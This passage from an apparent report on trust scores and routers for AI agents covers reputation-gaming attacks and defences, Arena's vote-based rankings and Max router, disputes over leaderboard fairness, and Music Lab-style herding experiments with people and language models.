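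Replacing checks with ratings also affects the borrowing. Suppose agent C is competent only at travel but gets good ratings for both travel and expenses because its answers are charming. If several agents differ in charm, their ratings in the two skills will be correlated even if their competence is not, so the adaptive formula would treat the skills as related and borrow more. Borrowing would also carry rater leniency from one skill to the other. If people who book travel rate generously and people who file expenses rate strictly, an agent with many travel ratings gets a higher expenses score than an equally good agent without them.

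Generous ratings also make agents hard to rank. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, found that 64% of low-wage data-entry workers on oDesk had received exactly five stars out of five. Kokkodis, in *Dynamic, Multi-dimensional, and Skillset-specific Reputation Systems*, reports that skill-specific scores were closer to a normal distribution and better at identifying workers likely to underperform.

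### One success in the wrong skill

Borrowing has a weakness even when every result is genuine. Suppose that an attacker registers an agent that handles a notes app perfectly and cannot do phone tasks at all. It completes B notes tasks and attempts no phone task. If the router treats the two skills as related, the agent's phone score is

score = (β × B × 1 + 0) / (β × B + 0) = 1

The zeros are the missing phone results. β and B cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves the agent's average in the notes app. With no failures, one success there gives the same score as 1,000, and β = 0.01 gives the same score as β = 1. The weight β was supposed to make results from other skills count for less, but it can do that only if the agent also has results in the skill being scored.

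Xia and Wang added such an agent to the AppWorld data. They chose notes and phone because the two skills are closely correlated among the real agents (0.86) and because scoring them separately gains 0.19 over one global choice. The router sent phone tasks to the attacker, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. In their sweep, the attack succeeded from β = 0.05 upwards, although algebraically any value above zero is enough. It also worked when the attacker split 24 successes among up to six identities.

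The attack can also mislead the operator about whether to use separate scores. Xia and Wang propose that operators decide by testing existing results, and use separate scores if they gain at least 0.03, a perfect choice would gain at least 0.05, and different agents win in different skills. When they included the attacker's perfect record on notes in the comparison, the measured gain fell from +0.19 to −0.06, which would lead an operator who trusted that figure to abandon separate scores where they were most useful.

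The cancellation explains why obvious defences fail. Limiting how many notes results count doesn't help, because one is enough, and lowering β doesn't help unless it is set to zero. Capping the borrowed contribution didn't stop the attack in the tests. Neither did the adaptive formula, because notes and phone skills really are related among honest agents. Xia and Wang could also reliably detect the attacker by looking for a perfect record in one skill and none in the other, but detection doesn't stop the attack unless the router acts on it.

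Their tests did not include a prior. With m imaginary results averaging 0.5, the attacker's phone score becomes

score = (β × B + 0.5 × m) / (β × B + m)

and β and B no longer cancel. At β = 0.1, one success in the notes app then gives a phone score of 0.52 if m is 2. To overtake a rival with a score of 0.80, the attacker needs more than 30 successes if m is 2 and more than 150 if m is 10. A limit on volume would now have some effect. Notes tasks may be cheap, though, so a prior makes the attack more expensive without preventing it.

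### Requiring direct evidence

Only one defence worked in Xia and Wang's tests. It stops an agent from borrowing its record in other skills when it has no result in the skill being scored. The attacker has no phone result, so its record on notes tasks no longer counts towards phone tasks. Regret returned to 0, and the 0.19 gain from separate scores remained.

An attacker can get around the rule by attempting one phone task and failing it. The failure counts as direct evidence, which allows borrowing again. After B notes successes, the agent's score is then 0.1 × B / (0.1 × B + 1), or 0.71 after 24 successes and 0.86 after 64. In Xia and Wang's test, the attack with one failure worked again at 64 successes. With two or more failures, it didn't work with up to 64. By this formula, beating a rival with a score of 0.80 takes more than 40 successes for every failure, so an operator could make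 the attack harder by requiring several direct results before allowing borrowing.

The rule closes one route to a false score, but a more direct one stays open when scores come from user ratings. An incompetent agent struggles to earn genuine evidence of success when a program checks the outcome. When people rate it instead, a friend can press thumbs up after one phone task, which gives the agent a direct record of one success out of one. Without a prior, its phone score is then 1, and the attacker doesn't need to borrow anything. On the public registries described earlier, such a rating can cost less than a cent.

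Xia and Wang leave subjective ratings to future work and don't claim to have solved the problem of fake identities. They cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that participants can always gain from fake identities in a reputation system that treats everyone alike. They also consider their division by main app coarse, since many tasks involve several apps. A finer division would leave fewer results for each score. The finest would have a separate score for every prompt, which the voting site Arena learns from people's votes.

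*TrustFlow* limits borrowing in another way. It gives each agent a list of numbers for its reputation in different topics, and when one agent uses another, it passes on reputation mainly in the topic of that interaction. In a test with 50 agents, an attempt to launder reputation through an intermediary had no effect on the search results. The most damaging attack lowered their precision by four percentage points, which is two results out of 50, since the test had ten queries with five results each. Precision measured only whether an agent worked in the right field, so an incompetent phone agent would still count as a correct result for a phone query.

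### The cost to an honest newcomer

The rule can't distinguish the attacker from an honest agent that is excellent with both notes and phones but new to phone tasks. Neither has a phone result, so neither may borrow. If a greedy router chooses only among agents with a phone score, the rule protects the router from a false record but also brings back lock-in, because agents without a phone score can't be chosen.

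If agents can register again for free, some disadvantage to newcomers is unavoidable. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a game in which players can cooperate or cheat and can change their names at any time, so any newcomer may be a cheat with a new name. They proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept bad treatment until they have built a record. Xia and Wang's attack also works for an agent that drops a bad record and returns under a new name, with as few as eight notes.

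Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to treat newcomers better. An entry fee makes a new name expensive, but it also keeps out honest participants who can't afford it. Alternatively, a trusted issuer can give each participant one identifier that isn't linked to a real name and can't be replaced. A company assistant already has something similar because its administrators decide which agents to register, so they can be less strict with newcomers than an open marketplace can.

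Pallais ran a field experiment to measure how a missing work record affects workers' job prospects. She offered ten-hour data-entry jobs on oDesk, and 3,767 workers applied at $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random and published a rating for each. Over the next two months, the inexperienced workers she had hired earned about three times as much as the inexperienced workers she had not. The hired workers' prospects did not improve while other employers could see only that she had hired them, but improved as soon as the ratings appeared. Evidently, many workers had been good enough for the jobs but had no way to show it.

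Pallais explains why employers hire too few beginners. The employer pays to try one out, and a public rating gives much of the benefit to the worker and to later employers. Similarly, an employee who asks an untested agent a phone question may get a poor answer while her colleagues benefit from the result. But the company both loses from her poor answer and gains from everyone's later good ones, so unlike a single employer on oDesk, it has a reason to send newcomers some trial queries.

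## Arena: from public votes to the Max router

Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, relies on volunteers for its trial queries. Anyone can question AI models there for free and vote on the answers. Arena ranks the models by these votes, and since early 2026 it has also used the votes to run a router called Max.

### One blind vote

Suppose a visitor to Arena asks for an SQL database query. Two unnamed models answer side by side, and she picks one answer, declares a tie or rejects both. The site reveals the models' names only after she votes, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Votes made after the names appear don't count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

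Her vote shows which answer she preferred, not whether either query works. To turn such preferences into scores, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two strengths. If the two models' scores are a and b, then

P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

The number 400 sets the scale, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model scoring 1389 has a probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−25/400)) = 0.536 of beating one scoring 1364, so it should win about 54 of every 100 votes that don't end in a tie.

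Arena's software finds the scores that make all the recorded votes most probable. Unlike a plain win rate, these scores account for the strength of each model's opponents. They also allow comparisons between models that have never been paired. If X beats Y in 60% of their battles and Y beats Z in 60% of theirs, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), giving X a predicted win rate of 69% against Z.

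One more win adds only about 0.12 points to the score of a model that already has 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, and about 0.35 points to the score of one with 1,000.

### A ranking for every prompt

In the overall ranking, a vote on an SQL question counts as much as a vote on a horror story. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* why separate rankings for narrow topics are impractical. SQL questions made up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts, and a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect around a million votes across all topics to rank models on SQL alone. A ranking for one kind of SQL query would take far more.

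"Prompt-to-Leaderboard" trains a language model to predict the ranking from the prompt. It starts with an existing model and replaces the last layer, which normally produces text, with one that outputs a strength for every model on Arena. For each recorded vote, this predictor calculates strengths from the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts those of the two competitors into the probability that one beats the other. Training adjusts the predictor to assign higher probability to the votes people actually cast. The predictor's only input is the prompt, so it can produce a ranking before any of the competitors has replied.

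Frick and colleagues trained predictors of several sizes on up to 1.5 million votes covering 130 models. The visitor's vote can now affect the two models' estimated strengths on other SQL questions and on any other prompts the predictor has learned to treat as similar. The predictor learns these similarities from the votes, whereas Xia and Wang's router needs a list of skills and a rule for borrowing between them.

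The plain Bradley-Terry model measures only relative strength, which is a problem for routing because a model can beat all its rivals and still be bad. Frick and colleagues therefore developed a version that also uses votes rejecting both answers, so the strengths carry some information about absolute quality. The probability of such a vote is 1/(1 + u + v), where u and v are positive numbers that grow with the two models' strengths. The expected share of these votes is a third when u and v are both 1, and a ninth when both are 4.

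The test of the predictions used 41,507 held-out votes on 34 models. The average ranking predicted these votes somewhat better than a coin flip, and the best predictor improved on the average ranking by several times that margin.

### Choosing under a cost limit

A router can simply pick the model with the highest strength for the prompt. If the operator also limits the average cost per query to C, the router chooses a probability p for each model so as to maximise

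Σ p(i) × w(i), subject to Σ p(i) × c(i) ≤ C

where w(i) is model i's expected share of wins on this prompt against a chosen mix of opponents, and c(i) is its cost. The probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose a cheap model costs 0.2 cents and wins 45% of the time, and an expensive one costs 1 cent and wins 60%. With a limit of 0.6 cents, the router sends half of such queries to each and wins 52.5%. It never needs to mix more than two models on a prompt. Frick and colleagues prove that this rule also gives the router the highest possible Bradley-Terry score as a competitor in its own right, provided that the Bradley-Terry model describes the votes correctly.

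The rule mixes models based only on price and estimated strength. It does not account for how uncertain the estimate is, so the mixing is not exploration. Without a cost limit, the rule is greedy and sends each prompt to the model with the highest estimated strength.

Between 19 and 27 January 2025, Frick and colleagues entered four sizes of the router in Arena's blind battles and collected 8,616 comparisons. The routers chose among 34 models, and all four scored higher than the strongest of these, Google's Gemini-exp-1206, which scored 1364. The best router scored 1389, which gives the 25-point lead used in the earlier calculation. Some of that lead is probably luck. The best router was the second-smallest, and Frick and colleagues consider its lead over the larger ones to be within statistical error. When each model was scored on its weakest category of prompts, the best router led the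 best single model by more, 51 points.

The largest router sent 31% of mathematics prompts to OpenAI's o1 and 37% of creative-writing prompts to Gemini-exp-1206. Only nine of the 34 models received at least 1% of the traffic on average. If ratings had come only from the router's own choices, the other 25 models would have received very few new ratings that could correct their scores.

Frick and colleagues also tried the method on LiveBench, a test of 1,000 questions whose answers a program can check. The largest router, trained only on people's votes, scored 59.3, more than any single model it could route to. So the votes contained at least some information about correctness.

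### Max

Max applies the idea as a product. It was online by February 2026, when Arena described it on a help page as a text-only option in Direct Chat, where a visitor talks to one model at a time. At launch, Arena said that more than 5 million votes powered the router, but it didn't explain the training method or say whether the method was Prompt-to-Leaderboard.

Before the launch, Arena entered versions of Max in the blind battles under code names. One, called theta-hat, ranked first overall with a score of 1500. Another, arcstride, which also factored in speed, scored 1495 and began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. By the Bradley-Terry formula, arcstride would win 49.3% of its battles against theta-hat, so voters judged its quality to be only slightly lower. Arena made the faster type the default.

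On 5 May 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, Max expanded to web search, image understanding, image generation and editing, and website code. Arena reports that, among the models it could call, Max ranked second in the two kinds of image editing and first in every other task. In image understanding, it sent 62% of battle prompts to gpt-5.2-chat-latest. Sending the other 38% elsewhere raised Max's score by 12 points, to three points above the best single model. If Arena measured the 12 points against using gpt-5.2-chat-latest for everything, that model scored about nine points below the best one. Speed may explain why it still received most of the prompts, since Max answered more than 20 seconds faster than the best model.

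All these scores come from Arena itself and measure how well Max pleases the same public whose votes trained it. Arena also says Max matched top models on standard benchmarks, though it had not specifically optimised the router for them.

Arena retrains Max periodically to include new models and compares Max only with models it could call at the time. Between updates, Max's estimates presumably stay fixed, as in a score snapshot, so a new model gets no traffic from Max until the next version. It can still collect votes in the blind battles, because Max doesn't select the models for them. Agent B in the expenses assistant had no second source of ratings like this.

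Arena has a second, more direct way to route queries using votes. *Routing Modes*, a guide to Arena's preview service for programmers, describes an "auto" setting that selects a model using live leaderboard rankings. By default, the setting keeps the first model it selects for the rest of a conversation.

### Does Max learn from votes on its own answers?

Theta-hat and arcstride got their scores from people's votes on Max's answers. Arena has not disclosed whether it uses those votes to help train later versions of Max.

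In ordinary use, Max generates few votes, if any, because Direct Chat normally has no voting. However, some direct conversations are interrupted by a battle, and the visitor returns to the normal chat after voting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has converted 10% of direct sessions into battles between two randomly sampled models since March 2026, and began counting these votes in the rankings on 12 May. Because the models are chosen at random, the votes don't simply go back to whichever model Max prefers.

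They can still reflect earlier choices. Arena found that a model had an advantage in these battles if it came from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation. So if Max sends most image questions to OpenAI, a later battle in the same conversation could favour OpenAI. Arena added a term to the Bradley-Terry fit that estimates this advantage and removes it from the scores, and another for a preference for the answer on the left. Arena also hasn't published whether conversations with Max are among the 10%.

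Votes on Max's answers would need careful handling if they entered the training data. Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles on mathematics and 40% on writing, with equal numbers of both. If Max sends it only mathematics and the votes count towards its overall score, its win rate appears to be 60% instead of 50%, which raises its score by 70 points. A predictor that takes the prompt into account would avoid this error, but it would get no new evidence on the model's writing. The model could then stop receiving writing prompts altogether while doing well on mathematics. Bandit routers such as FlyRoute deliberately send some queries to little-tried agents while learning from votes, but Arena has not described such a step in Max.

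### Who gets the battles

The separate battles protect newcomers only if newcomers appear in them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that some companies' models appeared far more often than others'. Their data, combined from several sources, covered 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

Several Cohere employees co-wrote "The Leaderboard Illusion". Cohere had submitted its own models to Arena, and the study began after one of these, Aya Expanse, seemed to get too few battles. Arena also has a commercial interest, because it sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks.

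Singh and colleagues measured the highest share of battles that any one model from each provider reached on a single day. It was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for the start-up Reka. The sample had only about 5,800 battles over three months, so chance probably inflated some of these daily peaks.

The totals are more certain. OpenAI's models accounted for 20.4% of the data and Google's for 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

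Arena replied that the critics had understated the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%, by quoting only the figure for fully open-source models. In the May 2025 version of their paper, Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% to fully open-source models and 29.7% to open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public although their training data or code may not be. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure.

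Arena also explained that it showed the best models more often, whichever company made them, because visitors prefer good answers. Even if this is true, the imbalance can remain, since a rule that favours high scores can still give most of the battles to companies that already lead.

More battles make a model's score more precise but don't in themselves raise it. After 1,000 votes, the 95% margin of error is about 22 points, and after 10,000 it is about seven. A rarely shown model can therefore be scored too high or too low for a long time, but its score keeps changing as long as it gets some battles.

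When Arena retires a model, the model keeps the score it earned on old prompts, even as the mix of prompts changes. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that Arena had almost stopped showing, although its public code listed only 47 as retired. About 88% of open-weight models had been retired, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the other three, because each model's score depends on its opponents' scores.

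### Choosing the best of many private tests

Companies can also test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Singh and colleagues found 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google. They identified the makers by asking the models, which is not fully reliable. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best one learns which variant voters like, and it also tends to pick one whose score was raised by luck.

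To show the effect of luck, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models scored between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the scores are consistent with equal quality. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection that a company can choose the luckier score.

The size of the advantage is disputed. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena estimated a gain of only 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the critics' result depended entirely on how much they assumed the scores vary.

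A rough calculation supports Arena's position on luck. With 3,000 votes each, models' scores have a standard error of about six points, so the highest score among 50 equally good models will be about 14 points too high on average. With only 1,000 votes each, it would be about 25 points too high. The excess shrinks as new votes arrive, because the chosen variant is no more likely than the others to be lucky again. If the variants really differ, however, the best one keeps its advantage. Arena considers this a benefit because the public gets a better model, though the benefit is to users whose taste resembles that of Arena's voters.

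Arena denied that the practice was secret or limited to favoured companies. It had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, and it said it had tested nine such models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

### When exposure improves the agent

In the earlier examples, exposure gave an agent more ratings but did not change how good it was. On Arena, exposure can also provide training data. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt the site sends to that model, while developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving them. Old prompts also help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

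Singh and colleagues tested how much such data might help. They trained three copies of a Cohere model on the same amount of material, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of a small Meta model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
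|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. Arena objected that no human had judged these answers and that a fixed test differs from its live battles. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its model ranking has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a test can rank existing models correctly and still exaggerate the gain from training on similar prompts.

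The experiment nevertheless suggests a second loop, in which a high score brings a model more battles, the battles give its company more prompts to train on, and the company's next model may then score even higher. Singh and colleagues tested only the effect of training data on win rate, and they don't know how much Arena data the large companies train on.

Max could feed this loop even if nobody votes on its answers. When it sends 62% of image questions to one model, that model's provider receives those questions. Whether the provider may train on them depends on its agreement with Arena.

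### The sampling rules now

Arena's organisers once proposed a rule that would favour pairs of models whose results were most uncertain. Under their formula, a pair with ten votes would be about 930 times as likely to appear next as an equally unpredictable pair with 1,000 votes. Singh and colleagues found no sign that the site was using this rule and recommended that the site adopt it.

The stated policy has changed several times since. In 2025, LMArena said that it showed the best models more often to please visitors, and new models more often so that their scores would settle quickly. Under its December 2025 policy, a model's chance of appearing rose with both its score and the uncertainty around that score. This combined the feedback loop from score to exposure with exploration of models whose scores were uncertain. By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*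 said that models typically had an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments such as extra battles for new or leading models.

The policy in force in October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the rule that sampling is typically uniform. It allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" but no longer mentions new or leading models as examples. It doesn't specify the size of the adjustments, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how often a given model appears. At least 20% of battles must be between two publicly available models, and the rest must each include at least one.

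Arena has adopted some of the critics' other proposals. It now keeps a public list of retired models. Since September 2025, it has also marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. It still sets no fixed limit on the number of private variants and doesn't require companies to publish the scores of those they drop.

Arena maintains that its scores remain unbiased however often each model appears, because the calculation gives more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs. If one pair has 100 votes and another has 1,000, each vote on the first counts ten times as much. This keeps the popular pairs from dominating the result, but the estimate for the first pair still rests on only 100 votes. LMArena acknowledged in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the method widens the margins of error. Reweighting also can't add votes for a retired model,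 or correct for a company choosing the variant that scored highest by luck.

### What blind pairing protects against

Random, anonymous battles solve several of the problems that affect the expenses assistant. Both models answer the same prompt, so neither gets a worse record because its questions were harder. A strict voter is equally strict with both. The site also collects results for models that a greedy router would have ignored. Voters don't see the models' names until after they vote, so a famous brand or a "top rated" badge can't influence them. The Music Lab experiment tested what happens without that protection by letting listeners see how popular each song already was.

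Singh and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recognise an anonymous model from its answers and then deliberately vote for it. Arena limits votes per IP address and, since September 2025, has removed votes from users with statistically abnormal patterns.

Hiding the models' names also doesn't change who votes or what they ask. Software developers are overrepresented among Arena's users. In one published set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A company's staff, who ask about contracts and expenses, could rank the same models differently.

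Blind voting does not show whether the preferred answer is true. In July 2026, Arena added a ranking based on factual accuracy as well as preference.

The expenses assistant could use blind pairs without copying the whole site, by showing employees unlabelled answers from both A and B for a tenth of its 1,000 monthly questions. As before, A answers 70% well and B 80%. If employees vote only when exactly one answer is good, and always for that one, B should get about 24 votes a month and A about 14. B would have about a 94% chance of being ahead after one month and more than 99% after three, even if A had all the remaining traffic. This would require 100 extra answers a month and some additional reading for employees. But an agent that wrongly approves every claim would probably win these comparisons too.

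## The Music Lab experiment and its repetition with AI agents

Arena hides the models' names until a visitor has voted, but many websites show a download count or an average rating beside every option before anyone chooses. A visible score can prolong early success by influencing which option people try and how they judge it afterward.

The feedback loop also depends on whether the score is a count or a rate. Suppose 200 people try one song and 40% of them download it, while 50 people try a better song and 60% download it. The weaker song has 80 downloads and the better one has 30, so people who follow the count will pick the weaker song and widen the gap. A trust score would be about 0.40 for the weaker song and 0.60 for the better one, because it doesn't directly increase with the number of people who try a song.

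### Forty-eight songs in separate worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. For two experiments in 2004 and 2005, they recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site popular with American teenagers.

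In each experiment, about 1,400 visitors entered an independent world, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight influence worlds of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. The site assigned people at random, and every world started with zero downloads. If a song did well in one influence world and badly in another, the difference came from chance and from people's reactions to it.

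The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in random order. The second used a single column, sorted by downloads in the influence worlds. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that visitors to the influence worlds who saw the grid had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song at the time and a 7% chance of listening to a song of average popularity. In the sorted column, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

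Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in its world. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and close to 1 when a single song has nearly all the downloads. The unpredictability of song i is the average difference in its share m between two worlds:

u(i) = average of |m(i, j) − m(i, k)| over all pairs of worlds j and k

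The overall figure is the average of u over the 48 songs. To get a comparable figure without visible counts, the experimenters randomly split the independent world into two halves 1,000 times. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) lists the values.

| Experiment | Inequality, counts hidden | Inequality, counts shown | Unpredictability, counts hidden | Unpredictability, counts shown |
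|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: grid in random order | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 2: column, sorted if counts shown | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.004 | 0.0127 |

The average song has a share of 1/48, or 0.021, so in the second experiment a song's share differed between two influence worlds by about 60% of an average share, compared with about 20% when the counts were hidden. Part of the increase comes from the sorting, because visitors tended to click on songs near the top of the column even when the order was random.

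Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent world, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Krumme and colleagues argue that the download counts changed only which songs people tried. Their model reproduced the results by letting popularity affect which song people chose, while keeping the chance of downloading it after listening fixed. This evidence is indirect, and a later experiment casts some doubt on their conclusion. Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 mostly older people, who downloaded 19% of the songs they played in the influence worlds and 14% in the independent world. The counts may have influenced their judgement of the songs, or only led them to better ones.

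These people also each listened to about twice as many songs as the visitors to the second experiment, and the outcomes seem to have been less unpredictable. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept good songs from being overlooked. The new audience also had different tastes. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier influence worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

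### A single planted vote

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested whether a visible score changes the ratings people give. On a news site similar to Reddit, the researchers gave some new comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. The researchers assigned comments to the three groups at random, so the groups should have been equally good on average.

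The planted upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%. The planted downvote had no lasting effect. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, comments that started with a downvote attracted more downvotes than untouched comments, but also more upvotes, so their final ratings did not differ significantly.

The 25% can't be applied directly to a trust score, because the planted votes also led more people to vote. If 10 people vote on a comment and 8 like it, its score is 8 − 2 = 6. If 15 people vote and 12 like it, its score is 12 − 3 = 9, which is 50% higher. A score based on the share of good ratings would be 80% in both cases.

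Readers could make that correction because the site kept showing them the comment, but a greedy router stops sending queries to agent B, so users cannot correct its score.

### Thirteen language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated Music Lab with 168,480 AI agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026). They used 13 language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave each agent a persona with an age, a gender, a country and favourite kinds of music. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could have seen them in training. The agents read the lyrics but heard no music.

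An agent first saw the 48 titles and picked four. It then read the lyrics of those four and decided which of them to recommend. Each model had 17 worlds of its own:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, without counts
- eight worlds of 720 agents with weak influence, where the titles appeared in random order with the number of earlier recommendations
- eight worlds of 720 agents with strong influence, where the list was also sorted by that number

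Hashemi and colleagues used a song's share of recommendations in the independent world as the measure of its intrinsic appeal to that model. They then compared two predictors of success in the influence worlds. They correlated a song's intrinsic appeal with its final share, and its share among the first 30 agents with its share among all later agents. They made the same calculations for the people in the original Music Lab data.

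| Population | Weak influence: first 30 | Weak influence: appeal | Strong influence: first 30 | Strong influence: appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.316 | 0.740 | 0.723 | 0.557 |
| GPT-5 | 0.823 | 0.885 | 0.889 | 0.815 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.947 | 0.741 | 0.858 | 0.779 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.792 | 0.305 | 0.998 | 0.118 |

With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the choices of the first 4% of agents almost completely determined the final shares. Appeal accounted for about 1% of the variation in those shares (0.118² = 0.014). Early choices predicted the final shares better than appeal did for all 13 models under strong influence, and for all but GPT-5 under weak influence. For people, early choices were the better predictor only when the list was sorted.

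The table somewhat exaggerates the difference between people and agents. Thirty visitors to the first Music Lab experiment made only about 35 downloads, spread over 48 songs, while 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations. Shares based on 35 downloads are very noisy, and noise alone lowers a correlation.

Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether the song rankings in each world came closer to the songs' appeal over time. They split the choices in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared the ranking in each half with appeal. Among people, the match improved in 15 of the 16 influence worlds. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with random order and from 0.58 to 0.66 with sorting. Among agents, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The agents' rankings might still have improved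 in a longer run.

More capable models followed the crowd less. For each influence world, Hashemi and colleagues calculated how far the shares p had moved from the shares q in the independent world:

D = Σ p(i) × log(p(i) / q(i))

D is 0 when the two sets of shares are the same. Under strong influence, models that scored higher on a general index of ability tended to have a lower D (rank correlation −0.85). Gemma 3 4B scored 1 on that index and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 48. But even the models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves. Letting each agent read 12 songs instead of four lowered the average D from 1.19 to 0.75, which fits Salganik and Watts's suspicion that more listening protects good songs.

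Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures only as a rough benchmark, since people heard real songs and chose how many to play. Also, the agents in each AI population were all copies of one model, and no song was objectively the right choice. Of the systems described so far, the experiment most closely resembles Cairn, whose AI raters can also see earlier ratings.

### When the score makes the choice

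Visitors to Music Lab could ignore the ranking. Even when the songs were sorted in a column, about half of the visitors never played the leading song, and a song in the middle of the list still had a 5% chance of being played by each visitor. These plays supplied new evidence about neglected songs, which could correct the rankings in the human worlds. A greedy router chooses by score alone and sends every query to the leader, so the other agents get no new ratings. Lock-in can therefore happen even if users don't see the scores or copy each other. Music Lab supports the general claim that ranking by past success can preserve early luck, but its figures don't measure how strong the effect is in a router.

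The evidence about ratings applies only to systems that show their scores to raters. An employee who has never seen A's trust score can't be swayed by it when she rates A's answer. If the assistant displays a "top rated" badge, or if employees choose an agent from a ranked list, the planted-vote experiment is relevant. An operator can easily avoid this problem by hiding the scores from raters, because the router can still use them.

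### Full trucks

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, July 2026) simulates a freight market in which language models choose the carriers. The market has 50 shippers and 20 carriers, and each shipper has one load a day for 30 days. A shipper sees each carrier's price, size and customer rating, among other details, and names three carriers in order of preference. The load goes to the first of the three that still has room that day. Carriers with more requests than they can serve raise their prices.

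On the first day, the three most popular carriers received 79% of all first choices on average. The shippers could not have copied one another, because they had not yet seen each other's choices. They had similar preferences, and in the same market, agents running on GPT, Claude and Gemini all had the same favourite.

The concentration then declined. By the last five days, the top three had an average of 46% of first choices over ten runs, compared with the 18% they would have had if choices were random. The 46% comes from a running count that gave older choices less weight.

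Live ratings made no detectable difference to this result. The share was 43% when Ezaki and colleagues froze the ratings at their initial values, and 46% when they showed each carrier's true reliability. With ten runs per version, the comparison could have missed a difference of up to about ten percentage points. Reliability also had no effect on deliveries in the simulation, so a shipper lost nothing by ignoring it. Ratings might matter more in a market where bad carriers lose goods.

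Carriers without ratings got work, unlike many of the beginners in Pallais's study of oDesk. The favourite carrier could serve only a few of the shippers who wanted it, so the others used their second or third choices. One carrier was in much the same position as agent B. Its true reliability was 0.90, but four early reviews had left it with a rating of 0.25. It carried 81 loads during the month and finished with a rating of 0.84.

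Ezaki and colleagues say that the refusals spread the loads, and that rising prices only affected how quickly this happened. When prices adjusted at a fifth of the normal speed, the unrated carriers still got 160 loads, compared with 196 at normal speed. But no run kept prices fixed, and even at the slowest setting they could rise fairly quickly. At that setting, a carrier's price rose each day by 2% times its excess requests divided by its capacity. A carrier with room for 60 tons and requests for 480 would raise its price by 0.02 × (480/60 − 1) = 14% in one day. The simulation therefore can't show whether refusals alone would have brought newcomers as much work.

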